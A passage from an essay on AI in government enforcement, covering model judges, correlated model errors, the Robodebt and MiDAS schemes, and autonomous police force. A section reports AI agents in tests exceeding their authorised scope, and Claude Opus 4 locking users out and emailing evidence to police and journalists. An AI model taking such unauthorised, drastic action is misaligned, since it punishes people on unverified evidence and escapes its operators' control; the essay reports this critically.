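Another group of researchers compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the law against what seemed just, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to give reasons made little difference, but asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them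 somewhat less rigid.

An agency that used such a model would therefore have to choose whether to tell it to follow the letter of a rule or its intent, the same two instructions that the researchers gave to separate groups of students for the speed limit. A single sentence in the model's instructions could change thousands of decisions.

A *Washington Post* column, reproduced in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggests that the judges' response to irrelevant facts shows either their fallibility or their wisdom. For penalties, it matters whether the law allows an excuse. If the rules let a benefits claimant miss an appointment for a good reason, a model that follows them closely should excuse a man whose mother was dying. If they allow no excuses, the model would stop his payments, whereas an official might pretend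 not to have noticed the missed appointment.

### The same case in different words

Models' answers varied much less than people's in the six experiments. This helps with equal treatment, but it is easier to give the same answer to the same text than to the same case described differently. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Jonathan Choi, 2025), which Kolt cites, found that models' readings of legal texts are highly sensitive to how the question is phrased.

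This could make an automated sanction unfair. If two drivers have the same excuse, but one writes it in fluent legal English and the other in a few misspelled words, the model might excuse the first and fine the second.

Before using a model, an agency could test whether its verdicts depend on how a case is worded. It could rewrite a case in 20 ways without changing any facts and count how many versions the model finds to be violations. If the model finds a violation in all 20, the wording probably does not matter. If it finds a violation in only 12, the agency should not let it impose a penalty. The test does not measure accuracy, because the model could give the same wrong verdict all 20 times.

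A government that buys a model to enforce its rules also gives the company that made it influence over how those rules are read. John Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal AI, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is now an exercise of legal judgment. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape these models, which makes them unreliable arbiters of what words mean.

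Posner does not expect models to replace judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The experiments leave out much of an enforcement officer's work. The researchers gave GPT-5 the facts in writing, so it did not have to find out whether there had been an accident. Many Dutch parking fines were wrong because facts were missing, and even a perfect reading of the law would not have supplied them.

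### Investigating and judging in one agent

An agent that gathers the evidence can also distort it. Suppose an agent investigates a claimant for suspected fraud and runs 20 checks on her, such as comparing her address with other records. If each check has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest person, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the agent puts only the alarms in the file, an honest claimant may look guilty. Whoever decides the case also needs to see the checks that found nothing.

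The agent also chooses what to look for. If it searches for undeclared income, finds a payment of €500 and stops, it will miss the message showing that the money was a loan from her sister. Human detectives make this mistake too, which is one reason to have somebody else decide the case.

Language models also build each step of an answer on what they have already written, which can compound their mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found that GPT-4 sometimes gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to support it, although it recognised 87% of those claims as wrong when shown them separately. Newer models, which can reason at length before they answer, may be less prone to this. But the experiment suggests that an agency should not let an agent judge a case in the same session in which it built the accusation.

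### Why three copies are not three judges

Starting a new session helps if the model can apply the law correctly but made a mistake earlier in the session and is repeating it. It does not help if the model's interpretation of the law is wrong, just as rerunning a plate reader on the same photo does not correct a misread plate.

Suppose a model wrongly finds a violation in 10% of innocent cases. If three judges each had that error rate and made mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong in only 2.8% of innocent cases. Three copies of the model would do much worse if most of its mistakes had a common cause. Out of 100 innocent cases, the model might get eight wrong because it misreads the rule and two because of random variation between runs. A majority vote would remove nearly all the random mistakes but none of the eight caused by misreading the rule. An official who saw a unanimous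 verdict might also trust it too much.

Using models from different companies is better, but their mistakes are not independent either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both gave a wrong answer, it was the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different companies.

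Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead both people and machines. The tests also did not involve penalties. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models grading other models' work gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. If an agency used one model to accuse and another to judge, the second might therefore be too likely to accept the first one's reasoning.

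Before relying on two models, an agency could give both the same innocent cases and count how often they are wrong together. If each is wrong in 5% of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 25 cases out of 10,000. If both are wrong in 300, the second model adds much less protection than it appears to. The same test would work for two human reviewers, who may share the same training and prejudices.

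### Acting beyond the mandate

An AI agent can exceed its powers because its tools often let it do more than its operators intended, whereas a speed camera can only take photographs. During tests in 2026, agents from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, acted outside their authorised scope, and some affected real organisations. Blycha and colleagues also cite published incidents in which deployed agents took irreversible unauthorised actions. None of these agents was working as an enforcement officer, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an enforcement agent would exceed its powers, but they show that instructions alone do not reliably limit what an agent does.

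Models have also detected violations, decided who was guilty and imposed sanctions without anyone asking them to. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on tests that placed Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where a user was doing something seriously wrong. When the model had control of a computer and instructions to take initiative, it frequently took drastic action, such as locking the user out of systems or emailing evidence to journalists and the police.

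Anthropic had made up the wrongdoing in those tests, but it looked real to the model. A model that acts on documents it cannot verify could just as easily punish someone over false documents planted by that person's rival.

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025) tested models from several developers and found that some reported suspected misconduct far more often than others. Telling an agent to act morally made reports much more common. Reports were rarer when the agent had a more complicated task, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. These findings are fairly encouraging for enforcement agencies, which can write detailed procedures, but they also mean that whether an agent stays within its powers may depend on how its instructions are worded.

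Anthropic has since asked Claude to rule out reporting misconduct without authorisation almost entirely, at least for now. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 says that such reporting could be justified in principle if the misconduct is severe, but that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and mistakes could do serious harm. Other developers may choose differently, and a model may not follow a written instruction in every situation.

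A model can still refuse to take part in something it considers wrong. This fits the proposal by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter for agents that will not carry out illegal orders, because refusing usually leaves a suspected wrongdoer's situation unchanged, while locking him out punishes him. But when a sanction takes effect by default, refusing to act also punishes him. For example, if an AI chip stops working unless an agent renews its licence, an agent that refuses to renew it shuts the chip down.

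### Limits outside the agent

An agency can limit an AI agent's tools instead of relying on it to stay within its powers. An agent that investigates benefit fraud could have permission to read files and draft letters but no access to the payment system. If it concluded that a claimant was guilty, it could only pass the case on.

The limits are harder to set when the agent does impose sanctions. Suppose it may suspend a payment for up to a week. If software checks only the length of each suspension, the agent could impose a new one every week and leave the claimant without money for months. The agency would have to anticipate this and also limit the total time a payment can be suspended. The students who coded the speed limit had a similar problem, since they had to decide whether many consecutive readings made up one offence or hundreds.

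An agent may also notice signs of offences outside its job. A parking agent that checks a number plate, for example, might find signs of insurance fraud. A police officer who found them could usually start another investigation. The agent could be given a narrower power, such as only reporting them to a named official. This keeps the useful information, but it also turns every parking check into a search for other offences, which the public may not have agreed to.

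### Officials also get it wrong

Supporters of automation can reply that agencies should compare agents with real officials, who also misapply rules and exceed their powers. In 2025, US officials ordered the termination of foreign students' records without a lawful reason. In Florida, police officers can show leniency by writing a lower speed on a ticket than the one they measured, though operators would take a machine out of service if it recorded false speeds. Nearly a third of all speeding citations in the state are for exactly nine miles per hour over the limit, just below the point at which the fine jumps. Researchers have found that officers gave this discount to minority drivers less often than to white drivers.

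The reply is a good answer to the demand that agents be perfect, but it is less convincing about the worst cases. An official who exceeds her powers can handle only so many files a day, whereas a faulty model may exceed its powers in every case at once. An agent with a slightly lower error rate than officials could still be more dangerous if all its errors occurred in the same week.

### What would settle it

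Researchers could test whether agents do better than officials by randomly assigning real cases to one or the other. They should start with minor cases. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal writer David Lat suggests that courts could try AI in such cases if all parties consent. He says he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" when he was contesting a traffic ticket. People who consent may differ from those who refuse, so researchers should randomly assign cases only among those who agree to take part.

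A panel of judges would then review the cases without knowing who had decided them. Since judges can disagree even about a simple accident, the researchers should add cases whose right answer they already know. They should count wrong penalties separately from missed violations, reword some cases to see whether the result changes, and include people who try to trick whoever is deciding. To test whether separating the jobs helps, they should compare agents that both investigate and judge with agents that only investigate and leave the judging to a different model.

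The trial would also have to record every action outside the official's or agent's authority, including actions that turned out well. Otherwise an agent that illegally searched a claimant's email and found real fraud would count as a success.

Detecting rare failures requires a very large trial. If an agent handles 1,000 cases without exceeding its powers, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. At that rate, a system that handled three million cases a year, roughly the lower estimate for Dutch scan-car fines, would exceed its powers in about 9,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a failure. Developers often replace their models within months, and researchers would have to repeat at least part of the trial for each new version.

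## Who answers for a wrongful sanction

Even a carefully tested system will sometimes punish the wrong person. Somebody then has to correct the mistake, pay for it and explain how it happened. Governments have had to do this on a large scale in Australia, where the Robodebt scheme unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people, and in Michigan, where the MiDAS system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

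### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records often cover much longer periods. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment in a class action against Robodebt, describes how the scheme dealt with this through income averaging. It spread the income on record evenly over the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported.

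Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit is reduced by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the government appears to have overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The system calculates a debt of A$5,850, though she owes nothing.

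Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage. But people who need benefits for part of a year often have casual or seasonal work, so the method was least reliable for the people it was most likely to check.

Each person received a request to explain the difference. If they did not supply enough information, the system treated the averaged figure as their real income and raised a debt. The government could then deduct money from their later benefits, seize their tax refund or take money from their bank account. Normally an agency has to prove a debt it claims. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that under Robodebt people had to disprove it, sometimes with payslips and bank statements that were years old. By late 2016 the scheme was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude,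 cruel and unlawful*. In 2017 a woman in Melbourne lost A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

The unlawful demands came to at least A$1.763 billion, or about A$4,100 per person. The government collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. These totals count every debt based on averaging, because the government had no legal basis for any of them. Some people turned out to owe money when officials recalculated their debts properly.

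The government could have stopped using averaging much earlier. A tribunal had rejected the method in numerous decisions, and the government had received legal advice against it, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement. The government did not appeal against the tribunal's early decisions, so no higher court ruled on the method. It conceded the point only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court. Most refunds followed in late 2020 (Services Australia, *Robodebt class action settlement*).

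### Two settlements

The first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million on top of the refunds, roughly the interest people could have earned on the money they had paid. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

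That conclusion rested on the documents available at the time. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, and thousands more documents became public. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and claimed that no legislation was necessary.

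The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that elements of misfeasance in public office appeared to exist, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). An official commits this civil wrong if they know, or recklessly ignore the possibility, both that they are acting unlawfully and that they are likely to harm someone. Two members of the class action used the new documents to try to reopen the first settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the deal in June 2026. Victims get A$475 million of this, minus A$35 million for the company that funded the lawsuit and some smaller costs.

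Under the settlement, people can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which can lead to a payment of up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a Robodebt contributed to a relative's death. People who received a notice and then supplied income details get nothing if officials used those details to calculate a different debt.

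Services Australia expects the individual payments to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*), so somebody who received a false debt in 2016 could wait 12 years. About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), which is less than a third of those with unlawful debts. The first settlement did not require registration. To get more than the minimum, people must also document harm from years ago. One victim objected that this again put the burden of proof on the victims.

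The system that caused the harm can also cancel out the compensation for it. Robodebt compensation would normally count as income and could reduce a person's benefits, so the government promised a special exemption, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

Taxpayers met the cost. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. According to The New Daily, the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

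### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission blamed people at several levels. Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had seen the February briefing but did not ask why the warning about legislation had disappeared. The commission found he had "allowed Cabinet to be misled". It also found that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

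The Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government employees, found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials had breached their duties 97 times. It could name former officials but could not fine or demote them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It reversed that decision in 2025 and reported in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that in 2017 Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison.

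Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on this evidence, because key admissions they made to the commission are not admissible in a criminal trial. The commission's power to compel answers helped establish what happened but made it harder to punish anyone. No court has ruled on whether any official committed misfeasance, because the government settled first.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and their employers had reported. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without human involvement.

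MiDAS also sometimes spread three months' wages evenly over the weeks in that period, the same mistake as in Robodebt. Someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed in February could seem to have hidden her wages. MiDAS also searched old claims, and many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they were back in work.

Fraud requires intent, and failing to answer a message does not show intent. MiDAS still treated a failure to answer as proof of intent to defraud, while Robodebt treated it as proof of the amount owed.

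The penalties were also far harsher. A person found guilty had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, with interest of 12% a year. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could seize tax refunds and part of a person's wages without first going to court. The penalties went into a fund that helped pay for the agency's administration.

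The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015, after nearly two years, and then reviewed its earlier cases. It reversed about 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone, and about 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. In all, it reversed about 44,000 findings. A reversal meant that the agency should not have treated the claimant as a fraudster, though some claimants still owed money because they had received too much by mistake.

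Human involvement seems to have helped, although the staff may have seen clearer cases. Even with staff involved, the share reversed was more than four times that for Dutch parking fines.

### Suing the state and its contractors

The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but the refunds did not compensate people who had lost a home or gone bankrupt in the meantime. Claimants sued the state in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, for taking their property without due process.

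The state first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. In 2019 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the date the state took the money, not the date of the fraud finding. This saved the claims of people who had not understood the notice until the state took their tax refund. The state then argued that only the legislature could allow people to claim damages for a breach of the state constitution. In 2022 the court rejected this by four votes to three. The state agreed to pay $20 million a few months later, about seven years after the lawsuit began.

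In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS*, the plaintiffs sued individual officials and the companies that had helped build and run MiDAS. American officials are normally immune from such claims unless they violate a clearly established right. In 2019 an appeal court let the due process claim against the officials go ahead, because the right to notice and a hearing before losing property was already clearly established. A lower court had accepted that the companies could in principle count as acting for the state, which would expose them to the same kind of claim.

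These rulings allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide whether the officials or companies were to blame. The state paid the compensation that claimants are known to have received. The agency's director faced a mild consequence for the 44,000 false findings of fraud, a transfer to another job by the governor's administration in early 2017.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that automation can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People can fairly be held responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from experience may develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee. If that behaviour harms someone, neither of them can fairly be blamed, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Philosophers have since applied the argument to deaths caused by armed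 machines.

The argument does not fit Robodebt or MiDAS. Both applied fixed rules, and anybody who worked through the averaging by hand for a worker with an irregular income could have seen the problem. Australian government lawyers saw it before Robodebt began.

Robodebt illustrates an older problem, which the political scientist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a small part to a bad decision, each can point to someone else. A minister relied on his department, which relied on another department's assurances. The official bodies also divided the blame differently. The Royal Commission held that Morrison should have asked an obvious question, but the anti-corruption commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others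 corrupt*. The two bodies were answering different questions, since a minister can fail in his duty without being corrupt.

Murphy's judgment suggests that some apparent gaps in responsibility are gaps in the evidence. In 2021 the scheme looked like a blunder that nobody had intended. Two years later, a public inquiry had made it possible to say who had received which warning and when. If a government never holds such an inquiry, there may seem to be a responsibility gap only because the files are closed.

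Matthias's argument is more plausible for an AI agent, whose verdict might change because of the wording of a letter. An official could not have predicted that particular mistake, but she could have known that the agent made unpredictable mistakes, and could have measured how often before letting it impose penalties. Anyone who releases a system without measuring this is responsible for taking the risk.

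### Blame for the nearest human

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for the failure of a complex system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both emphasised the operators' errors, although confusing instruments and automation had made those errors much more likely.

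In a later example, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The woman in the driver's seat, whose job was to supervise the car, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish's case studies show that this happens, but not how often. Blame for Robodebt and MiDAS did not fall mainly on junior staff. The findings of misconduct over Robodebt concerned ministers and senior officials, perhaps because the system had left ordinary staff so little to decide. In these cases the human nearest to the machine was the person accused, who had to find the mistake, collect the evidence and correct the result, and was held responsible if she failed. Tudge's media strategy shifted more blame onto the people accused.

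Elish's warning applies more directly when a person must approve each sanction. A Dutch parking officer is easy to blame for a wrong fine, even though someone else designed the job so that he has only seconds to check each case. A government that adds a token reviewer to an automated system gains someone to blame, but may not reduce the number of wrong penalties.

### The deployer's responsibility

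Others think there is no gap, because whoever chose to use the system is responsible. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that responsibility gaps appear only if people decide to build and use autonomous machines without settling who will answer for them.

This view fits how both cases ended. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. Beach thought that misfeasance by individual officials would have been difficult to prove, but that once it was proved, making the government liable would have been "smooth sailing". The state also paid in Michigan.

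An advantage of this view is that victims do not need to find out which official or line of code caused the mistake. But a government pays with public money, some of which comes from the victims. It also pays late. Morrison approved the plan in February 2015 and had moved to another ministry by September, more than four years before the scheme ended. A bill that the treasury pays a decade later is unlikely to deter the next minister who wants quick savings.

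Making the deployer pay is therefore a good way to compensate people, but it does little to deter officials. Deterring them also requires consequences for individuals, which depend on evidence of who knew what.

### A named owner and a record of each case

One remedy is to make a named person responsible for each system before it starts. She would confirm in writing that its penalties have a legal basis and that somebody has measured its error rate, and would have the power to switch it off. If officials had been required to state on a form which calculation Robodebt used and which section of the law permitted it, leaving averaging out of the Cabinet proposal would have been much harder. Without the power to stop the system, the responsible person would just be someone more senior to blame for errors she could not prevent.

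Canada's directive on automated decisions comes close to this, since it makes the senior official in charge of a programme responsible for meeting the directive's requirements. The EU's AI Act will require human overseers from December 2027, but they need not be the people who chose the system. Since 2024, Australian government policy has required agencies to name officials accountable for AI, but the policy is not a statute, and a formula as simple as income averaging might not count as AI.

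A second remedy is to keep a log from which an outsider can reconstruct each case. It should contain the data, the version of the rule, the notice, whether the person opened it, and the name of anyone who approved the sanction. The benefits systems in Colorado and Texas lacked such records, and Calo and Citron add that the makers of the Arkansas care algorithm could not or would not explain it in court. In Michigan, officials could have seen from a log of thousands of unopened questionnaires that a failure to reply was not an admission of guilt.

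A case log would have been less useful for Robodebt, because each debt was easy to recalculate, but people could not see why the government had adopted the method. A system's log should therefore include the legal advice about it and the reasons for launching it, although governments usually treat these as confidential.

The AI Act will also require high-risk systems to log their operation automatically, and most users will have to keep the logs for at least six months. That is a short time, given that some Robodebt cases surfaced years later. Under the GDPR, people can already demand an explanation of the procedure that an automated decision actually followed, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in February 2025. In Australia, the Royal Commission recommended a body to monitor automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.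 In March 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, was still calling for stronger regulation in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

### Automatic refunds

Under strict liability, whoever imposes a wrong sanction has to pay even if nobody was careless. A legislature could also require an agency that discovers a fault to search its records for everyone affected and refund them, with interest and a fixed sum for the trouble, without waiting for them to apply.

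This would reach many more people than a settlement that requires registration. Paying A$1,750 to each of the 381,000 people from whom the Australian government had collected money would have cost about A$667 million, compared with the A$475 million it set aside. Victims with severe losses would still need an individual assessment.

Making an agency pay for each mistake it finds also gives it a reason not to look for mistakes. Michigan reviewed its own cases only under pressure from lawsuits and politicians. An independent auditor would therefore have to check a random sample of penalties, including uncontested ones.

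Existing law only partly covers the harm from wrongful automated sanctions. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm from unlawful automated decisions, but an organisation can escape liability by proving that it was not responsible for the harm. New EU product liability rules make software companies strictly liable for defects in products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. These rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property, but not money lost through a wrong fine.

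### Making the maker pay

Morse considers a way to pursue the company that makes an automated legal system. Her main example is timekeeping software that deducts two 15-minute breaks a day from employees' hours even when they work through them. At $10 an hour and 200 working days, each employee loses $1,000 a year. Across 10 million workers, the loss would be $10 billion a year, but an ordinary lawsuit against one employer would recover only a tiny fraction of that.

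In her scheme, the government would take action directly against the software maker. The maker would be strictly liable, and once the government had proved the mistake in one case, a multiplier would extend the damages to all similar cases. The maker would handle the dispute for its users, and some users could no longer bring their own. The maker would include the expected cost in its prices, making legally risky software more expensive than compliant software.

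Morse presents this as a thought experiment and does not recommend it. She worries that individual claims would lose importance and that the law would drift in the government's favour. Her proposal also covers software that companies use to obey the law, whereas a government used MiDAS to enforce it. The government would be unlikely to sue over a system it had ordered, so the people it had wrongly penalised would need the right to bring the claim.

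With that change, the multiplier could be powerful. Suppose a claimant proves that a fault in a system like MiDAS cost her $1,000, and the records show that the fault affected 40,000 people. The maker would owe $40 million, close to the roughly $47 million that Michigan reportedly paid for MiDAS. A company facing that risk would probably insist on testing the fraud module or refuse to supply one that ran without human review.

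Liability would also depend on who chose the faulty rule. If officials told a contractor to treat silence as fraud, making the contractor pay the whole amount would be unfair, though the contractor might share the blame for agreeing. Robodebt is a harder case for Morse's proposal because the central mistake was the government's own decision to use averaging. Suing a software supplier would not have held the people who made that decision responsible. No country had adopted a general rule like Morse's by 2026, and the EU's product liability rules are the nearest equivalent for the kinds of harm they cover.

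## When the sanction is physical force against a person

A government can refund a fine with interest. If the police kill someone by mistake, it can pay the family but cannot undo the death. Weaker weapons can do permanent harm too. A rubber bullet can blind a person, and someone who falls after an electric shock may suffer a fatal head injury.

Force also has a different legal purpose from a fine, which punishes a breach that has already happened. The police may use force only to stop something, such as an attack or a dangerous suspect's escape. A robot might see a man steal a phone, identify him correctly and give him an electric shock as a penalty. If he had already put the phone down and raised his hands, the shock would be illegal, however certain the robot was of his guilt, because the police have no power to punish people by force. Some countries still flog people whom a court has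 convicted, but the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, considers even that a breach of the treaty.

An automated system could therefore use force lawfully only to prevent harm, and it would have to judge when force was needed.

### Spring guns

Courts dealt with machines that use force long before AI. In 1967, after several break-ins at their empty Iowa farmhouse, Edward and Bertha Briney rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door. It badly injured the leg of Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars. Although Katko was guilty, Iowa's Supreme Court upheld an award of $30,000 against the Brineys in *Katko v. Briney* (1971). They could not lawfully have shot a petty thief themselves, and they had no greater right to do so with a trap.

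The trial judge had told the jury that such a trap could be justified against someone who was endangering human life. The objection was therefore that the device could not distinguish a burglar from a murderer. A robot with cameras and a language model might sometimes be able to distinguish them, so it matters exactly what the law would require it to determine.

### The tests for police force

The UN's main principles on police use of force and firearms date from 1990. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a clinic at Harvard Law School, draws three tests from these principles and related standards. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must also be a last resort to protect life. A police killing that fails any of these tests violates the right to life.

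Suppose a man holding a kitchen knife stands ten metres from a police robot and a bystander. The robot can measure the distance and calculate that if he runs at five metres a second, he will reach the bystander in two seconds. But a shot is necessary only if he poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. He might be about to attack, but he might also be suicidal, or have run out of his kitchen after a burglar. Human Rights Watch argues that officers read intentions from a person's voice and face, partly because they are human themselves, and that a machine may miss these signs. The man may also behave differently in front of a robot, and if he panics, it could mistake his fear for aggression.

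Detection systems also make mistakes about weapons. In October 2025 a gun-detection system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. Security staff reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know it had been cancelled and reported it. Armed officers handcuffed the sixteen-year-old before they found the crisps. The human check failed, but the officers searched him without firing. A robot that acted on the first alert would have hurt him before security staff reviewed the image.

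As with parking fines, a low false positive rate can still leave many innocent people among those flagged. A detector that wrongly flags one unarmed person in 10,000 would flag about ten unarmed people at a festival of 100,000. If only five people there had guns, most of those flagged would be unarmed.

The last resort test requires police to try other means first, such as persuasion, if they can. A robot can talk through a loudspeaker, but Human Rights Watch sees little prospect of one calming a standoff as well as a person could. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in a 2014 report to the UN General Assembly that unmanned systems can generally use force on someone but cannot capture him. An officer might grab a man's arm, but a drone that carries only a stun gun has few other options, so it will reach its last resort sooner.

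Proportionality depends partly on quantities, which machines handle well. A robot could deliver exactly the same shock every time and record it. But the right amount of force also depends on what the person has done and what state he is in, and Heyns doubted that machines could make such judgements about human life.

Some limits on force are simple enough for a machine to check. Heyns suggested, for example, that police should not use tasers on people standing on walls or tear gas in closed spaces. A stun gun with a camera could be designed not to fire at someone on a wall, even if an officer pulled the trigger. The software would only have to detect a condition that rules out force, not judge whether force was justified. It would need testing, because wrongly blocking a shot could put an officer in danger. Heyns argued more generally that technology which lets the police control force better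 also gives them a greater duty to do so.

### Whether better machines would be enough

Human Rights Watch thinks machines are unlikely ever to read people as well as a person does, but advances in technology could prove it wrong. Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024) argues that such advances would only replace one problem with another, because a machine with a fixed program cannot keep reassessing a changing situation, while one that adapts to subtle changes in behaviour becomes too unpredictable to control.

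Human officers also adapt and can be unpredictable. Amnesty can reply that an officer, unlike a robot, can explain himself and stand trial. However, a legislature could make the police chief answer for the robot's actions.

Human Rights Watch also argues that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as a set of data and violates their dignity, however well the machine performs, because it cannot understand the value of a life. This resembles the demand that a judge be someone who could also be a defendant, since a robot has no life to lose. The obvious objection is that if robots killed fewer innocent people than officers do, the people spared would probably care more about being alive than about who made the decision. Someone who holds the dignity view can accept this and still think the state should not kill that way, just as someone can oppose torture even if it works.

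Heyns considered the case against autonomous weapons stronger in policing than in war. A soldier may usually attack an enemy fighter for being on the other side, but a police officer has to consider the individual and his intentions. The police also have a duty to protect the people they may have to use force against. In 2016 Heyns and another UN expert recommended that officers always "remain personally in control" of the release of force at demonstrations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

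### Who made the decision

A person decided to use force in the best-known case of a police robot killing someone. In July 2016 Micah Johnson shot dead five police officers in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After hours of gunfire and negotiation, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it towards him by remote control and detonated it. The police chief, David Brown, had approved the plan and said any other option would have put officers in grave danger. Critics replied that Johnson was cornered and the police could have kept waiting. A grand jury declined to charge the officers.

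Six years later, in November 2022, San Francisco's board of supervisors voted eight to three for a general policy that would let the police kill with remotely controlled robots if lives were at imminent risk and other options would not work. Only a few senior officers could have authorised this. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later and barred the police, at least for now, from using robots to kill.

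In June 2022, nine days after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced plans for a drone that could stun an attacker, and proposed stationing these drones in schools. The company's AI ethics board had recently voted eight to four against even a limited trial with the police. Nine board members resigned over the announcement, and Axon paused the project. Because human operators would have decided when to fire, the dispute was more about remote force and surveillance in schools than about a machine making the decision.

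The idea returned in 2025, when Florida funded a trial of school drones made by Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company. Its pilots would fly the drones remotely and could pepper-spray an attacker or crash a drone into him. Indian police had already used human-controlled drones in February 2024 to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi.

Heyns described a product much closer to the Brineys' shotgun, a system developed by a German company that automatically released tear gas if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. The warning gave people a chance to turn back, but a deaf intruder, or one who did not understand the language, might not have known he was in danger.

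### A machine has no life to defend

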